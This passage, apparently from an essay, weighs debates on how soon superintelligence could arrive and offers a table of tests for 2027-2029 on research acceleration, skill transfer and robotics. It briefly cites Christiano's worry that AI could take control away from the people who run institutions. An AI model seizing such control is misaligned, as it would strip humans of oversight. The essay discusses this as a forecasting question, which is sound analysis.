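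Intelligence does have many sides, but AI could still overtake people on each of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to leave people far behind on only a few intellectual tasks, as it has in chess. In 2026, research mathematics became one of those tasks. An AI that does research also doesn't need to be clever to be powerful if a company can run a million copies of it at high speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about how fast the world will change. A superintelligence that designed a new drug in an afternoon would still have to wait for patients to take it. However, institutions limit AI only while people control them. Christiano fears that AI would take that control away, and if he is right, the argument is less reassuring.

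### Tests before 2029

Each of these disagreements should produce some evidence within two years.

| Question | Evidence for superintelligence soon | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI keep speeding up AI research? | Outside testers find a leading company progressing at four times its pre-2025 pace | The pace stays near double, although AI does much more of the work |
| Do skills carry over? | Publishers who don't know the author accept AI's novels as often as professionals' | They still reject nearly all of them, while AI's mathematics keeps improving |
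| Can AI learn on the job? | An agent with six months at a firm does much better than a new copy with the same notes | The new copy does just as well |
| Do experiments limit progress? | A company keeps up its pace for a year without adding computing power | Progress slows as soon as computing power does |
| Does AI need new methods? | A robot running a language model learns a new household job in minutes | Only robots with a different kind of model can do this |
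| Are people already near the limit? | AI clearly beats teams of trained forecasters on elections and wars | The best AI only matches them |

Erdil and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but by 2027 he expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably be doing all AI research by the end of that year. If AI can do simple jobs like folding laundry by then but AI research still needs people, Erdil will have been right that AI can become much more general without an intelligence explosion.
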